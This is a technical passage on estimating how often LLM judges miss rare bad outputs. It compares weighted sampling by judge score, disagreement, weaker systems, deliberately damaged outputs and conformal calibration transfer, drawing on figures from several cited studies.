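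When 1% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 contains no bad ones 37% of the time. In those samples, the plausible range for the true negative rate runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the actual rate of 99%. Shen and colleagues also prove that errors in estimating how the judge treats good outputs matter more when failures are rare. At 7.5% bad outputs, a one-point error in the true positive rate causes about 12 times as much bias as a one-point error in the true negative rate.

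### Ways to collect more bad outputs

Labelling a random sample of outputs requires no weights. Every other method makes some outputs more likely to be sampled than others, so the analysis has to correct for this with weights.

| Source of bad outputs | Weight for each labelled output | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | Equal | Later outputs resemble the sample |
| Sampling by judge score | Number of outputs with that score, divided by the number labelled | Every score has enough labelled outputs |
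| Sampling by judge disagreement or low confidence | One divided by its chance of selection | Every output has a known chance above zero |
| Weaker systems | Equal within a human label; the labels' true shares for overall averages | The judge scores their failures like those of the system in use |
| Deliberately damaged outputs | Same as for weaker systems | The judge scores artificial faults like natural ones |

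### Sampling by judge score

The judge rejects bad outputs more often than good ones, so the rejected outputs are a good place to look for failures. In the example, the judge rejects 558 of 10,000 outputs, of which 188 are bad, and accepts 9,442, of which 562 are bad. If people label 100 rejected and 100 accepted outputs, they find about 34 bad ones in the first group and 6 in the second, or 40 in total. A random sample of 200 outputs would contain about 15.

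But the judge rejected 34 of these 40, so its true negative rate looks like 85% instead of 25%. Weighting each labelled rejected output as 5.6 outputs and each accepted one as 94 brings the estimate back to 25%. The estimate's precision still depends heavily on the six bad outputs that the judge accepted.

| 200 human labels | Bad outputs found | Margin of error, overall share of bad outputs | Margin of error, true negative rate |
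|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, simple count | 15 | ±3.7 points | ±22 points |
| 100 rejected, 100 accepted, weighted | 40 | ±4.4 points | ±15 points |
| 50 rejected, 150 accepted, weighted | 26 | ±3.7 points | ±14 points |

Labelling more rejected outputs finds more bad ones but gives a worse estimate of how many bad outputs the judge misses. The sample with 150 accepted outputs estimates the overall share as well as random sampling does, and estimates the true negative rate clearly better.

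Conformal thresholds have the same problem, because the method assumes that the calibration items at a quality level are typical of that level. Suppose a developer collects human ratings for 100 answers at each of the five scores LLaVA-Critic gives on MLLM-as-a-Judge. People would rate about 92 of these 500 answers 1, compared with 56 in a random sample of the same size, but too many of the 92 would be answers the judge also scored low. Without weights, an 80% coverage target gives a threshold of 2 for label 1, which covers only 62.5% of all answers that people rate 1. Weighting would raise the threshold to 3.

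Weights can't help if the developer looks for low-quality answers only among those with low judge scores. If people label only answers that LLaVA-Critic scored 1 or 2, the residuals for label 1 are all 0 or 1. The threshold is then at most 1, so it covers at most 45.5% of the worst answers, whatever the coverage target.

### When confident scores hide failures

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026; a different Liu from those in earlier sections) tested score-based sampling on data that people had already labelled in full. One dataset, AttributedQA, has answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, with labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten equal groups by an automatic score and used 250 human labels per system.

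Taking the same number of labels from each group worked well. Ordinary random sampling had a mean squared error 2.96 times as large for one system and 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on three sets of preference comparisons. Once the sample was spread across ten groups, the best linear correction based on the scores would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

The study then gave more labels to groups where the automatic scores implied more uncertainty. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. That system's highest-scoring group had scores close to 1, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5. People had found that only 77% of the answers in this group had proper support. A developer would expect to find about six of the group's 23 failures with 25 labels, but only about one with 5.

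Making the scores less extreme before calculating the allocation helped in 20 of 27 tests, partly because it moved the allocation closer to an equal one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well, and finds the largest savings when the judge does so on a large part of the data. For rare bad outputs, a developer would have to check that the judge also predicts the ratings of failures in that part well, not just the variation among acceptable outputs.

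A pilot can reveal failures that the scores miss, but it is risky to use its labels both to allocate the remaining labels and to compute the final average. Liu and colleagues did this with a pilot that took a fifth of the budget. If a pilot happens to find no failures in a group, the group gets few additional labels, and that chance result keeps a large weight in the final average. The pilot-based allocation did worse than the one based on scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations beat the score-based one for 17 systems, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

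The same study shows that better estimates for individual systems can lead to worse comparisons. With 100 labels per system, the uncertainty-based allocation picked the wrong system as the best in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1% for equal allocation.

### Sampling by disagreement or low confidence

Another approach is to label outputs on which several judges disagree. This finds mistakes that only some judges make, but not mistakes they all make. In the study of programming feedback, all 14 judges accepted the same 26% of the invalid items, so a search based on disagreement alone would not have found them.

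Choosing texts by low confidence has a similar limit. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares random sampling with two other ways to choose texts for human labelling. One takes the texts with the lowest confidence. The other trains a model to predict the judge's mistakes and samples texts in proportion to their predicted error, mixed with 10% uniform sampling.

The uniform part is important because it gives every text some chance of selection, so weights can correct the sample. Selecting only the texts the judge scored least confidently would leave the rest with no chance, which would be a serious gap for a judge as overconfident as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

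The uniform part should also not be too small. In a 200-label sample, 10% is 20 outputs, and one or two of those would be bad if 7.5% of all outputs are bad. If the judge was confident but wrong about one of them, that output could get a very large weight and dominate the estimate.

### Weaker systems and damaged outputs

A sample of a weaker system's outputs contains more bad ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used such a sample to check a judge. For each type of score, experts labelled 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's score levels, without seeing which model produced an item or how the judge scored it. Taking equal numbers from each model kept the check from concentrating on whichever model produced many borderline answers. The agreement figures describe this balanced sample, so applying them to all the answers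 would require weights.

Reweighting good and bad outputs to match their real shares can't correct for systems failing in different ways. Suppose the judge rejects 60% of a weak system's bad outputs but only 25% of those from the system in use. If 7.5% of the outputs from the system in use are bad, a developer who applies the weak system's true negative rate will estimate 2.8%. Using an equal mix of failures from the two systems raises the estimate to 4.1%.

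Damaged outputs are even easier to produce. A developer can change a number in a correct answer, remove a step from a proof or add an unsupported claim to a summary. Each change comes with a likely label, but people still need to check the label, because some changes make no real difference and some original answers may already have been bad.

If the judge rejects 90% of the damaged outputs, using that rate in the example would put the share of bad outputs at only 1.8%. A low rejection rate is more informative, because a judge that misses an obvious planted error half the time is unlikely to do well on subtle natural ones. Damaged outputs are therefore useful for ruling out a judge, but they give a poor estimate of its true negative rate.

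A small random sample of natural failures can reveal a large difference in how the judge treats them and damaged outputs. If the judge rejects 90% of damaged outputs but only 4 of 15 natural failures, chance can't explain the gap. Fifteen failures are too few to detect a smaller difference, such as rejection rates of 40% and 25%.

### Moving a calibration to new outputs

An existing labeled dataset would be the cheapest source of bad outputs if a judge's calibration carried over to new data. *SCOPE* (2026) tested this for judges that compare two answers and can decline to decide when unsure. A confidence threshold is set to keep the error rate among their decisions at 10%. The threshold carried over well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult. But when it was calibrated on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, error rates on harder ones reached 20%. Calibrating on harder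 benchmarks and testing on RewardBench gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%, so the judges declined more often than necessary.

Podkopaev and Ramdas weighted calibration items to correct for changes in the share of each label. Weights can also correct for changes in the texts themselves, but these weights are hard to estimate because two collections can differ in many ways that don't affect the judge's errors. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh and colleagues, 2026) first reduces each item to features that help explain those errors, then calculates the weights from these features alone. In tests with new models, new ways of generating responses and new topics, coverage was closer to the target than with other calibration methods. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses this method while training a language model, whose responses move away from the calibration data as it learns.

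*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested a similar correction on factual claims in medical answers. It put easier questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set, which made coverage too high in some risk groups and too low in others. Resampling the calibration set to resemble the test set moved coverage closer to the target in each group.

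*CS-WCP* (2026) addresses changes in the mix of requests to a judge when the new mix isn't known exactly. It sorts requests into fixed groups, estimates each group's share of the old and new data, and builds prediction sets that allow for errors in those estimates. The guaranteed coverage is below the target by an allowance for this uncertainty, and by more if the outputs within a group have also changed.

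As with label weights, the misses can still fall mostly on bad outputs. Weighting also can't create examples that the old dataset lacks. If the dataset has five outputs rated 1, weighting them can't provide the nine that a separate 90% threshold requires.

Before relying on a calibration from elsewhere, a developer can test it on new bad outputs, but a small test can only show that the calibration fails, not confirm that it works. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the same warning about its own check of judges recalibrated across domains, which can be used to reject a judge but must not be used to approve one. With a 90% coverage target and 15 bad outputs, five or more misses would be good evidence of a problem. But if coverage were only 75%, the sets would still miss two or fewer of the 15 about 24% of the time.
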